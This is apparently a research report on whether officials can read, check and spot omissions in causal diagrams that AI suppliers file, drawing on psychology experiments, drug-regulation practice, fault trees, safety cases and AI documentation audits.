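Diagram size alone seems to have a modest effect on how well people use causal diagrams. In *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg gave 598 people eight everyday problems with diagrams of between 2 and 11 variables. The share of correct answers fell from 0.76 with the smallest diagrams to 0.70 with the largest. Every participant had a diagram, so the experiment doesn't show whether even the smallest ones were better than no diagram. The largest were about the size of the one-year benefits diagram, but much smaller than one with all forty of the system's inputs.

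Korshakova and colleagues tested 797 other people on diagrams that contained a feedback loop. Accuracy was 0.74 with a loop and 0.69 without one, which is encouraging for anyone who wants suppliers to document retraining. But the diagrams with a loop had only one, between two variables that increased each other. In one problem, staying focused improved time management, which in turn helped people stay focused. The right answer was to hire staff and delegate, and nobody had to work out what the loop would do over time. An official would have to do that to see why investigators keep returning to the same district because of past finds. Kleinberg and Marsh also tried a question about a feedback loop but left it out of their analysis because it was hard to interpret.

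Samantha Kleinberg, a computer scientist, co-wrote all the studies of decision-making described so far. The studies use similar questions, and their participants were mostly Americans recruited online, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if separate research groups had found the same results.

Müller, a psychologist in Dresden, criticises the questions. Many of the wrong answers were implausible, such as ordering takeaway pizza to lose weight, and the task was largely to find the variable that matched the right answer, so extra detail could only make it harder. She therefore tested 47 people on a subject they knew nothing about, how to trim horses' hooves. Each person rated treatments for five hoof problems from −5 to 5, with a different amount of causal information for each problem. Several treatments would help, but for different reasons.

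Even a simple diagram made a large difference. People rated harmful treatments −1.6 on average without causal information, and −4.6 when they saw a single line showing whether each treatment helped or harmed. Adding the steps by which a treatment worked changed much less. For the problem without causal information, 25 of the 47 people chose a treatment that removed only the symptom, such as disinfecting an infected crack. For the problem with the full mechanism, 22 did, but the number who chose the treatment aimed at the most distant cause rose from 2 to 11.

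Some participants later told Müller they had mainly looked at whether a line meant "helps" or "harms". Others said they had preferred the treatment with the shortest chain. Officials who read the benefits diagram this way would notice the arrow from blank boxes to selection, but probably not the longer path from ethnic origin.

### When ignoring the diagram is right

In all these experiments the researchers decided which answer was correct and drew the diagrams to support it. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues asked one question about Robert, who has high blood pressure and wants to reduce his risk of diabetes. Their correct answer was blood pressure medication. One participant thought doctors prescribe too many drugs and chose exercise instead. The researchers marked this wrong, although it is partly a disagreement about medicine rather than a failure to read the diagram.

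Participants often considered factors that the diagram left out, such as side effects and whether a person would keep to a diet. One thought a healthy diet was the hardest option, while another thought it was one of the easier ones. Some complained that the diagrams were oversimplified. Among participants who saw a diagram, those who said they relied only on the information provided were the most likely to answer correctly.

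An agency would want its caseworkers to compare the supplier's diagram with their own experience, because the diagram may be wrong. The experiments on decision-making show that experienced people may not follow a diagram, but not whether experienced staff would be bad at criticising one.

### Rejecting a wrong diagram

In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) tested whether people can tell that a diagram is wrong. In a laboratory in Zurich, 414 people chose between two advisers in each of 18 rounds. Each adviser had a diagram linking an investment, a payoff and two other variables, and recommended an amount to invest. In 14 rounds one of the diagrams was right. Participants could open up to 18 charts showing how the variables were related in simulated data, and they earned more if they followed the better advice. Nobody explained how to check a diagram against the charts.

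The reasoning they needed would also be useful at the benefits agency. Suppose a supplier files a diagram with a single chain:

first language → blank boxes → score

If the diagram is right, language and score may be related across all claims, but not among claims with the same number of blank boxes. An official could test this on claims with three blank boxes. If people who wrote in a second language still have higher scores than the rest, the diagram is wrong or incomplete.

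Ambuehl and Thysen estimate that about three fifths of their participants could use comparisons both across all cases and among similar ones. About a quarter could use only some of the evidence, and 17.5% made no consistent use of it. The average participant chose the right diagram in 10 of the 14 rounds, compared with the 7 expected from guessing. Even participants who generally understood the task chose at random in about one round in five. Tripling the payments made no difference.

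These are impressive results for a group in which only 22.5% had taken a course in causal inference. However, 64% had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which is probably a much higher share than on a typical council.

The participants also had the data and a rival diagram, which an official might not have. The charts showed the true relationships, without the noise or gaps of real records. The two diagrams in each round were identical except that two variables had swapped places, so participants knew where to look. A supplier would file only one diagram, and the official would have to think of alternatives to it. Ambuehl and Thysen also left out pairs of diagrams that fit any set of records equally well, and such pairs may arise in real filings.

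In the other four rounds both diagrams were wrong, but participants still had to pick one. They spent an average of 68 seconds on these rounds, compared with 50 on the rest. In the three rounds where one diagram contradicted the data less than the other, between 57% and 69% of participants chose it. That was sensible under the rules, but a public buyer should be able to reject both suppliers.

Being able to check a diagram doesn't help people who don't check it. In Ambuehl and Thysen's online pilots, more than 80% of participants didn't open a single chart. Müller abandoned an experiment because over half the participants never looked at information that would have warned them of harmful side effects. A regulator that attaches data to a filing can't assume that anyone will look at the data.

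Ambuehl and Thysen also hid the diagrams and the data from participants and showed them only what each adviser predicted, so they couldn't check the advice. About a third of the time, participants chose the adviser who promised the highest payoff. This fell to less than a tenth when the researchers rearranged the same figures to show what each choice could pay if the other adviser was right. A procurement officer comparing two sales brochures is in a similar position. A table showing what happens if each supplier is wrong might help her more than either supplier's diagram.

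### Misleading readers with true data

Data may not protect a reader if the supplier chooses which variables to show. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) study this mathematically in *Causal Persuasion*. In their model, a sender can't falsify data but can decide which variables the reader hears about. A naive reader accepts any diagram that the data don't contradict, while a sophisticated reader accepts an arrow only if the data rule out the alternatives.

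Even a sophisticated reader can go wrong. Suppose an MBA degree does nothing for earnings, but able and sociable people earn more and are also more likely to take one. Work experience also raises earnings but is unrelated to who takes the degree. A business school publishes accurate data on degrees, earnings and experience, but none on ability or social skills.

A careful reader will find that degrees and experience are unrelated overall but related among people with the same earnings. Given only these three variables, that pattern occurs when degrees and experience both affect earnings. The reader therefore wrongly concludes that the degree raises pay.

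An employer who wants to correct this mistake has a harder job, because they have to disclose every common cause of degrees and earnings, which here means both ability and social skills. Disclosing ability alone isn't enough, because degrees and earnings are still related among equally able people. A real case could have dozens of common causes.

A campaigner who suspects that an arrow in a supplier's diagram is false would face the same problem. If the supplier claims that living in a certain neighbourhood makes people more likely to commit fraud, the campaigner would need to identify everything that affects both where people live and whether they commit fraud, and would need data on all of it. The result can also work against a supplier. If two variables are related in the records and the supplier has drawn no arrow between them, a sophisticated reader won't accept the missing arrow until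 the supplier has disclosed all the common causes of the two variables.

Burkovskaya and Starkov assume readers with perfect data and unlimited patience, so real officials would be easier to mislead. Officials could partly protect themselves by choosing some of the variables and requesting the data on them.

### Noticing an omission

Noticing what is missing from a diagram is harder than checking what is there, and the experiments provide the least evidence on this task. The most relevant experiment is in *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, by Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh. They first asked 72 people to name the causes of various things, such as grey hair. They then drew three versions of a diagram for each of eight topics: a complete one, one without the most frequently named cause, and one without the least frequently named cause. For grey hair, these causes were ageing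 and illness.

They showed the diagrams to 150 other people, who saw one version of each topic and rated how much they trusted it from 0 to 6:

| Version | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Complete | 4.27 |
| Without the best-known cause | 3.95 |
| Without the least-known cause | 4.50 |

People trusted a diagram less when it lacked a cause they expected to see, but they trusted it more than the complete version when it lacked a cause that few of them would have thought of. The differences are small on a seven-point scale, but they are worrying because an honest supplier that includes something officials don't know about, such as the effect of this year's checks on who claims next year, might be trusted slightly less than a supplier that leaves it out.

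Kleinberg and colleagues then tested diagrams that lacked just one step of a chain. Average trust among 149 people was practically the same for complete diagrams (3.95), diagrams without the step nearest the effect (3.94) and diagrams without the first step (3.90). When the researchers pointed out the missing step, the most common explanation participants gave was that other parts of the diagram implied it.

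In the benefits diagram, a supplier could drop first language from the start of the chain and keep the arrow from blank boxes to selection. The remaining arrow would be true, and the diagram might look just as trustworthy. However, the experiment used familiar topics such as earthquakes, and few officials would say that blank boxes obviously imply a second language.

The ratings don't show whether anyone could find an omission. A reader may trust a diagram slightly less without being able to name what is missing, and Kleinberg and colleagues never asked participants to name it. They added the missing cause back in orange, then asked why it might have been left out. The listed answers included the author's ignorance, the complexity of the topic and disagreement among experts. Deliberate concealment wasn't listed, although an official should consider it among the first explanations when a supplier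 has drawn the diagram.

The researchers also concluded that people don't always read a missing link as "no effect". This weakens a theoretical advantage of diagrams over prose, since a missing arrow is a definite claim only to readers who know the rule. Their remedy is to keep the expected variable in the diagram and mark it as having no effect. A regulator could also ask for the claim in words, for example "Investigators' findings do not depend on the score once they have opened a case." An investigator who has the score on her screen could object to that sentence without knowing anything about diagrams.

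### From volunteers to officials

None of these experiments tested procurement officers, council members or benefits staff, and none used a diagram of an AI system. The closest evidence on professionals is a study of diagnosis that Müller reviews, in which causal diagrams helped both expert clinicians and novices ask about more informative symptoms. This is promising because an official reviewing a filing also has to decide what to ask next.

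The results on reading probably apply to lawyers and officials too. If online workers can learn what an arrow means from a page of instructions, a lawyer can as well. Officials would also have trouble finding the relevant part of a large diagram, so the regulator should expect to highlight paths or provide smaller extracts.

The finding that diagrams hinder people on familiar topics is much less certain to apply. Caseworkers know about forms and claimants, but most officials don't know how a supplier trains its model, so the same diagram would be only partly familiar. Officials would also have more than a minute to read it and could ask colleagues or the supplier, whereas participants in the experiments worked alone.

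Ambuehl and Thysen's results apply only where officials get usable data and someone proposes an alternative. The agency has records of scores and findings, but nobody records whether the claims investigators don't check are fraudulent, so an official could test the link from first language to blank boxes but not every arrow in the diagram.

When deciding whom to ask, an agency shouldn't simply pick the people who feel most confident. Zheng and colleagues compared what participants thought they knew with their scores on a short quiz. For personal finance, the two were unrelated. For diabetes, people who rated their knowledge highly scored slightly lower.

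### An experiment with officials

A researcher could fill much of this gap with a fairly ordinary experiment. The participants would be procurement officers, caseworkers, council members and campaigners. Each would get a short description of how an agency works, including its forms, its staff's screens and the way it retrains its system, together with the supplier's account of the system. The researcher would simulate the systems, so that the true causes are known, and plant a fault in some of the accounts:

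| Planted fault | What a careful reader could notice |
|---|---|
| No arrow from score to recorded fraud | Investigators see the score before they start |
| No variable for first language | The agency offers the form in only one language |
| No arrow from checks this year to claimants next year | Checks delay payments by several weeks |
| A false arrow from weekday to actual fraud | Random checks find equal fraud on every day |
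| None | Nothing, because the account is correct |

The study would randomly assign participants to four groups. One would get a model card and a questionnaire like those vendors fill in now. The other three would get the full list of direct effects, either as a paragraph, as a diagram, or as a diagram with sentences explaining the most important missing arrows. The paragraph and the diagram must contain the same facts, or the diagram group might do better only because it had more information.

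The researcher would score the four tasks separately. To test reading, the researcher would ask participants what the supplier claims. To test deciding, participants would choose between contract terms, such as paying for frauds found over one year or two. To test whether they can reject a wrong diagram, the researcher would give some of them charts from the agency's records, some a rival diagram, some both and some neither. All of them could answer "I can't tell" or reject every diagram they were shown. Comparing the four groups would show how much of the success in Zurich depended on the data and how much on the rival diagram.

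For omissions, the researcher would start with an open question, "What, if anything, is missing?", because a list of possible omissions would give the answer away. Objections to the correct accounts matter as well. Someone who objects to 60% of the faulty accounts and 55% of the correct ones can barely tell them apart, and is a much less useful critic than someone who objects to 40% and 5%, even though the second person misses more faults.

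Suppose 20% of readers find a given omission with today's documents, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold, the study needs about 140 officials in each of four groups, or 560 in all. Recruiting that many busy people would be hard. Having each person read several systems' documents would reduce the number needed, but not proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

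Some of the planted faults should come from people other than the researcher, because real suppliers know which omissions would embarrass them and could choose ones that readers are unlikely to notice. The researcher could pay other participants to play the supplier, with a bonus for every fault the officials fail to spot, and test the officials on those accounts too.

The comparison between the paragraph and the diagram would matter most for designing a documentation requirement. If officials found as many faults from the paragraph as from the diagram, a regulator could require the list of effects and leave the diagram optional. If only caseworkers noticed the missing variables, the agency should show them the filing before the procurement officer signs the contract.

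## The record of other diagrams in regulation and engineering

No officials took part in the experiments on causal diagrams, but officials and engineers in other fields have relied on diagrams for decades. Drug regulators read causal diagrams of medical studies, safety engineers draw trees of possible failures, and security analysts use maps of how data moves through software. Researchers have counted the errors in some of these diagrams and tested readers on others.

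### Drug regulators and causal diagrams

A company that can't run a randomised trial may compare patients whose doctors prescribed its drug with patients who received something else. If doctors reserve the drug for their sickest patients, more of those patients than of the others may die, even though the drug works. Severity is then a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Researchers adjust for it by comparing patients who were equally ill.

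Researchers shouldn't adjust for every variable. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment would hide the benefit. They use a causal diagram to work out which variables are confounders and which lie between the drug and the outcome.

FDA's draft guidance *Real-World Evidence* (2024) recommends including a causal diagram in every protocol for a real-world evidence study. The company's researchers draw the diagram, and FDA's reviewers read it. The guidance also recommends that companies finish the protocol before starting the study, which makes it harder to redraw the diagram to suit the results. Neither recommendation is binding, and FDA still listed the document as a draft in May 2026.

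Other authorities ask for less. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which treatments to offer. In *Methods for real-world studies of comparative effects*, NICE expects companies to outline their assumptions about what affects what, "ideally" in a causal diagram. The advice is part of a framework that NICE introduced in June 2022 and updated for the fourth time in September 2025, according to Walker's *NICE updates real-world evidence framework to include new guidance on unstructured data*.

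Drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its M14 guideline on safety studies mentions causal diagrams only as something researchers can use to identify confounders. The guideline took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026. Two weeks earlier, the US FDA had issued it as final but non-binding guidance, *M14 General Principles on Planning, Designing, Analyzing, and Reporting of Non-Interventional Studies* (2026).

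The European Medicines Agency (EMA) decided against covering causal diagrams in its guidance. Its *Reflection paper on use of real-world data in non-interventional studies* (2025) recommends identifying confounders systematically, including those for which the company has no data, and drawing a picture of the study design, but it doesn't mention causal diagrams. Some commenters on the draft had asked for them. According to EMA's *Outcome of public consultation on the Reflection Paper* (2025), the agency refused because the paper was about principles and not specific methods, which change over time.

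That is a reasonable argument against writing any one notation into law, and it would apply to AI filings too. But EMA didn't follow it consistently. The same paper recommends a specific method, target trial emulation, in which researchers describe the randomised trial they would ideally have run and then imitate it with existing records.

So even in medicine, where regulators employ people who can read causal diagrams, none of these four authorities requires one.

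### How medicine finds its mistakes

Medical researchers can sometimes compare an observational study with a randomised trial, as in NICE's example of hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies had found that the therapy reduced the risk of heart disease in women after the menopause, but a large trial found that it increased the risk. A later team reanalysed the observational data and traced the difference to women who had already been taking hormones for some time when the study began. These women had survived the early period of treatment without heart disease, so they made the therapy look safer than it was. When the team included only women who were starting treatment, the results agreed with the trial.

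The mistake concerned who entered the study. A researcher could have included this in a causal diagram, but only after thinking of it. The benefits agency's records have a similar fault, and random checks would do for the agency what the trial did for the hormone studies.

Researchers can also estimate how much an omission would matter without knowing what they omitted. In another of NICE's examples, a team compared two lung cancer drugs using data from different sources and found that patients on one of them lived longer. The team calculated that an unmeasured confounder would need a relative risk of 2.2 to explain the whole difference. None of the measured confounders was nearly that strong.

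A regulator could ask an AI supplier for the same calculation, but only on a numerical result, such as "Our system selects both language groups at equal rates once we account for blank boxes." A diagram without functions contains no number to test this way.

### Errors in published causal diagrams

Peer reviewers and editors at leading medical journals are probably among the best-qualified readers of causal diagrams. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examines 72 diagrams from 66 studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. All the studies used their diagrams to choose variables, so Deng and Du could compare the adjustments each diagram implied with those the researchers made.

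| Finding | Share of diagrams |
|---|---|
| The researchers said they drew the diagram while designing the study | 36% |
| They cited published evidence for the arrows | 15% |
| They gave no basis for the arrows | 70% |
| They reported using expert knowledge | 15% |
| They failed to adjust for every confounder in the diagram | 28% |
| They adjusted for variables that the diagram gave no reason to adjust for | 32% |
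| Their adjustments differed from the diagram in either way | 54% |

Some of these differences have an innocent explanation, since 15 of the 19 studies that left out a confounder lacked the data to adjust for it. Deng and Du didn't measure how much the differences changed the studies' results. Still, a reader could have found every difference by comparing the diagram with the list of adjustments, and the journals published the studies anyway.

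The benefits supplier could make the same mistake by filing a diagram of one system and running another. A regulator can check for this with fairly little effort if the supplier also files the list of fields the model receives. Software can then flag any field that has no arrow to the score, and any arrow from a field the model doesn't use.

An older and broader review, *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020), found less openness. It covered 234 health articles published between 1999 and 2017 that reported using causal diagrams. Only 144 of them (62%) made a diagram available. Of those, eight cited evidence for at least one arrow, and none reported testing the diagram against the study's data. These researchers drew their diagrams voluntarily and would have lost little by publishing them, whereas a supplier might have commercial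 reasons to disclose as little as possible.

The typical diagram had 12 variables and 29 arrows, slightly under half the number possible. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one, so Tennant and colleagues recommend assuming an arrow between any two variables and justifying each omission. Under that rule, the supplier would have to justify 33 omissions in the one-year benefits diagram. Forty inputs alone would give 780 pairs to consider. A regulator might reasonably ask for reasons only where a missing arrow matters most, such as between the score and what investigators record.

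The review also provided unplanned evidence of how accurately people read causal diagrams. Eight of its authors, nearly all of them specialists in health data, counted the variables and arrows in each article's largest diagram, and colleagues then checked the counts. The first count was wrong for 39% of the diagrams, almost always because someone had miscounted the arrows. Each extra arrow raised the chance of a mistake by 1.6 percentage points. The error rate was 30% for diagrams whose arrows all ran from left to right or from top to bottom and 41% for those with no consistent direction, but this difference could be due to chance.

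A council member doesn't need to count arrows, but someone who misses an arrow while counting could also miss it while tracing a path from ethnic origin to selection. A numbered list of arrows alongside the drawing would prevent most of these mistakes.

### Would two experts draw the same diagram?

If experts who know a system equally well draw different diagrams, a regulator can't treat every difference between its own diagram and the supplier's as a fault. There is little evidence on whether they do. Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024) note in *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation* that little applied research exists on how best to create these diagrams. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, a review of published methods, found limited information even on how to consult experts. The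 two lending experts in Kareem and Çeliktaş's study agreed well, but they were describing a simulated world with five variables.

Indirect evidence suggests that experts often disagree. *Let's DAG in*, an article for researchers who study animal behaviour, cites a project in which 174 research teams analysed the same two datasets. Their estimates varied widely, and some teams found effects in opposite directions. A main reason was that the teams included different variables. The article argues that a diagram would help reviewers see whether a study's authors had made a statistical mistake or held a different view of what affects what.

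*Reflection on modern methods* describes a way to use such disagreements. Patients, clinicians, health service commissioners and people from industry drew diagrams at a workshop, then commented on diagrams that the researchers had drawn from the literature. The researchers combined features of all the drafts into a set of diagrams instead of choosing one as correct. A benefits supplier could likewise file two diagrams if it is unsure, for example one with an arrow from this year's checks to next year's claimants and one without.

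Readers can also draw diagrams. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, explains to its evidence reviewers how to use causal diagrams to look for bias in published studies. A regulator's staff could do the same for the benefits system, and should probably draw their own diagram before opening the supplier's. Experiments on fault trees give a good reason for that order.

### Fault trees

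A *fault tree* starts with one failure at the top and works down to the events that could cause it. Engineers join the events with gates. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate means all of them must happen. The tree therefore shows how the causes combine, which a causal diagram does not. Engineers at nuclear operators and aircraft manufacturers draw fault trees, and safety regulators read them.

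Suppose the benefits agency stops an honest person's payments only if an investigator wrongly records fraud *and* a second officer misses the mistake. If the first happens in 2% of checks and the second officer misses 10% of those mistakes, the engineer's tree gives a rate of 0.2%. But if nearly all the mistakes come from one overworked office, whose second officers miss 40% of them, the true rate is close to 0.8%. The tree has the right events and gate, but it omits the office's overwork as a common cause of both errors.

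Experts can draw very different fault trees for the same system. In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra asked ten teams to estimate how often a safety system in a nuclear plant would fail. According to Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the highest estimate was about 25 times the lowest, and the gap widened after the teams saw one another's work. When they all had to use the same tree but could choose their own data, the highest estimate was still about nine times the lowest. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about what could cause the failure, not just how likely each cause was.

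Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether readers notice missing branches. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be to blame. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the ignition, plus one for "all other problems". Other participants saw a tree with only three of the six. Anyone who noticed the missing branches should have added those branches' share to "all other problems".

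| Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 8% | – |
| Without starter, ignition and mischief | 14% | 47% |
| Without battery, fuel and engine | 23% | 61% |

The last column comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree. Experienced car mechanics made the same mistake, although they know that batteries go flat. Later research suggests that people partly spread their estimates evenly over the branches they see, so the figures may exaggerate how completely people forgot the missing ones. Either way, the drafter's choice of branches changed what readers thought was likely.

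This is the best evidence that expertise doesn't protect readers against omissions. A caseworker may know that people who write in a second language leave more boxes blank, and still not think of it while reading a diagram that shows fraud as the only cause of blank boxes. She would be more likely to mention it if someone asked her, before she saw the diagram, why people leave boxes blank.

### Safety arguments

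A *safety argument* has a claim at the top, such as "This aircraft is acceptably safe to fly", with smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Engineers often draw it as a tree of boxes, joined by lines that mean "supports" rather than "causes". The argument and its evidence make up a *safety case*. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes the safety case, and a regulator or independent assessor reads it.

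Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) found many examples of bad reasoning in real safety arguments. Their paper, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, sorts the mistakes that such arguments can contain into groups, including circular reasoning, ambiguous language, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence. A reader can notice a circular argument from the text alone, but has to know what evidence should exist to notice that some is missing.

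Some computer scientists have proposed writing safety arguments in formal logic so that software can check them. Graydon (2015) examines whether this would help in *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?* Software can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't check whether the premises are true or whether someone has left out an inconvenient test. Formal notation may also exclude readers who know the machinery well but can't read logic. Graydon found no good evidence that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and proposed experiments to test whether they do.

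His objection also applies to causal diagrams. A program can correctly trace every path through the supplier's arrows and still miss first language as a variable if the supplier left it out. The notation may put off the caseworker who could have supplied that variable.

The worst-known failure of a safety case came from careless work and had little to do with notation. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably began when fuel reached a hot air duct. BAE Systems had recently finished the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2009), who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* that a competent safety case would have caught the danger. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and QinetiQ had approved the work without checking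 it properly. He found that many of those involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for more than thirty years was safe.

The Nimrod safety case looked thorough and had a qualified author and an outside reader, but these didn't help because nobody was really trying to find a fault. A benefits agency that has already announced its new fraud detector would also have a reason not to look hard for faults in the supplier's diagram.

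AI companies have started to use safety cases too. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced them for its models and requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It is too early to know how many flaws the reviewers find. OpenAI could find out by planting a few errors in some of its safety cases and counting how many the reviewers report.

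### Experiments in software and security

Security analysts often work from data-flow diagrams. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 24 people security questions about software made of many small services. Each participant worked both with the source code alone and with the code and a diagram. Their answers were 41% more likely to be correct with the diagram.

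The diagram also linked each item to the relevant lines of code. Participants who said they had used the links gave correct evidence for their answers about four times as often as the others. Participants chose whether to use the links, so those who did may simply have been more careful. But the feature is easy to copy. A supplier could attach a source to every arrow in its filing, such as a line of code, a paragraph of the investigators' manual or a table of past claims.

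This experiment shows that a diagram is better than no diagram, but not that it is better than a table of the same facts. Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2017) compared the two in *Model comprehension for security risk assessment*. They gave students in Italy and Brazil, 69 in one study and 83 in the other, a description of the security risks to a computer system, as a graph for some and a table for others. The students then answered questions such as which weaknesses a given threat could exploit. Those with the table answered both simple and complex questions more completely and precisely.

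Tables are good for looking up facts, so the result may not extend to tracing a long path. But it suggests that a regulator shouldn't insist on a drawing if officials will mostly use the filing to find out which inputs affect the score.

Checking whether a description is adequate is much harder than looking something up. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people formal rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid, and asked whether the rules would keep the robot safe and let it finish its task. The participants saw the rules as logical formulas, in words or as decision trees. They were right only 45% of the time on average, and the format made no real difference.

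Participants tended to approve whatever they saw, so they did better on adequate rules than on faulty ones. Those who already knew formal methods did somewhat better than the others, but they were overconfident and about as sure of their wrong answers as their right ones.

Reviewing rules is difficult because the reader has to imagine everything they allow. Suppose a contract requires the agency to pay a cleared claimant within ten days. A reader could easily miss that the agency may still open a new investigation on the eleventh day and demand the money back. An official reading a causal diagram has a similar problem with missing arrows, because she has to think of effects that nobody has drawn. A specific case to try out might help her, such as what happens to a claimant who writes in her second language and leaves four boxes blank.

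Training helps even less with quantities that build up over time. *All Models Are Wrong* (Sterman, 2002) describes a task in which 172 graduate students at MIT saw a graph of how many people entered and left a shop each minute. Almost all (94%) could say when the most people entered, but only 42% could say when the most people were in the shop, and 30% when the fewest were. The number inside grows as long as more people enter than leave, but many students picked the moment when the most people were entering.

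Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) followed this up in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* They replaced the line graph with bar charts, tables and plain text, simplified the data, and used more familiar settings, but people kept making the mistake. Many seemed to assume that a total must rise and fall with its inflow.

An official could easily make this mistake about the fraud detector's training data. Suppose the system holds 20 past finds from one district and drops 5 old ones each year:

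| Year | New finds | Old finds dropped | Total at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12 | 5 | 27 |
| 2028 | 10 | 5 | 32 |
| 2029 | 8 | 5 | 35 |

A system that allocates checks by total past finds could send more investigators to the district each year even as new finds fall, because the total keeps rising. An official who sees new finds falling might expect it to send fewer. The diagram's arrows can't show these amounts, so the supplier should calculate the totals and print them in the filing.

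## What a duty to file diagrams would change

Existing AI documentation, some voluntary and some compulsory, gives some indication of how suppliers would probably respond to a duty to file causal diagrams. Researchers have measured how many developers, employers and public agencies produce these documents and how much information they include.

### What developers write voluntarily

Developers who share models on Hugging Face decide for themselves how much to put in a model card. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,000 cards and found that developers filled in the training section most often, while limitations and environmental impact were among the sections they skipped most. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but over 80% contained nothing on interpretability, or how the model reaches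 its results. Many cards mentioned limitations, bias or safety tests only superficially.

Developers of popular models are more likely to write a model card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of about two million models on the platform had a card, with a median length of about 238 words. Among the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, 99.6% had one, though *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes the cards' quality as very uneven.

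*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) counted entries for about 98,000 models and found training datasets listed for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. An earlier count of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found training datasets listed for 14%, but the two counts may have defined disclosure differently.

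The newer count also found no statement of intended use for any model. This is hard to believe, because *Learning From the Best* (2026) found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The software probably looked for a labelled field and missed the same information in ordinary prose. To find gaps in thousands of filings automatically, a regulator would therefore have to prescribe the fields.

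The largest developers don't disclose much more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several of the 100 indicators harder to satisfy, and that some of the 13 companies were new to the index. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. Suppliers of fraud detectors might likewise disclose just enough to avoid embarrassment unless buyers rewarded better filings.

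### New York's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results online, and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students looked for these documents at 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

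These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies could use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit. Some employers may not use such tools at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law.

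Employers also have a reason not to find out what an audit would show. The fines come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and had collected 116 audits by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The city kept no central collection, and some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

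Even a published audit could mislead. The law requires auditors to compare the rates at which groups advance. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's rate is 0.8 of the men's, just enough to satisfy a common rule of thumb. But if another 40 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women who didn't advance, the true ratio would be 0.57. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could turn many acceptable results into unacceptable ones.

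According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems. When the auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, staff sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

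A law on causal diagrams could avoid some of this. It could require every supplier of software that helps to select claims to file either a diagram or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one, so that filing nothing would always be a breach. A public register could keep every version with its date. The comptroller's findings are harder to guard against, since ratios between groups are much easier to check than a causal diagram.

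### Public registers

Britain's algorithm register allows a rough comparison of filing before and after it became mandatory. The government launched the register in November 2021 and required central departments to use it in 2024. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous year. Departments and other bodies had therefore published only about six records in the first two and a half years. The total had risen to 125 by spring 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

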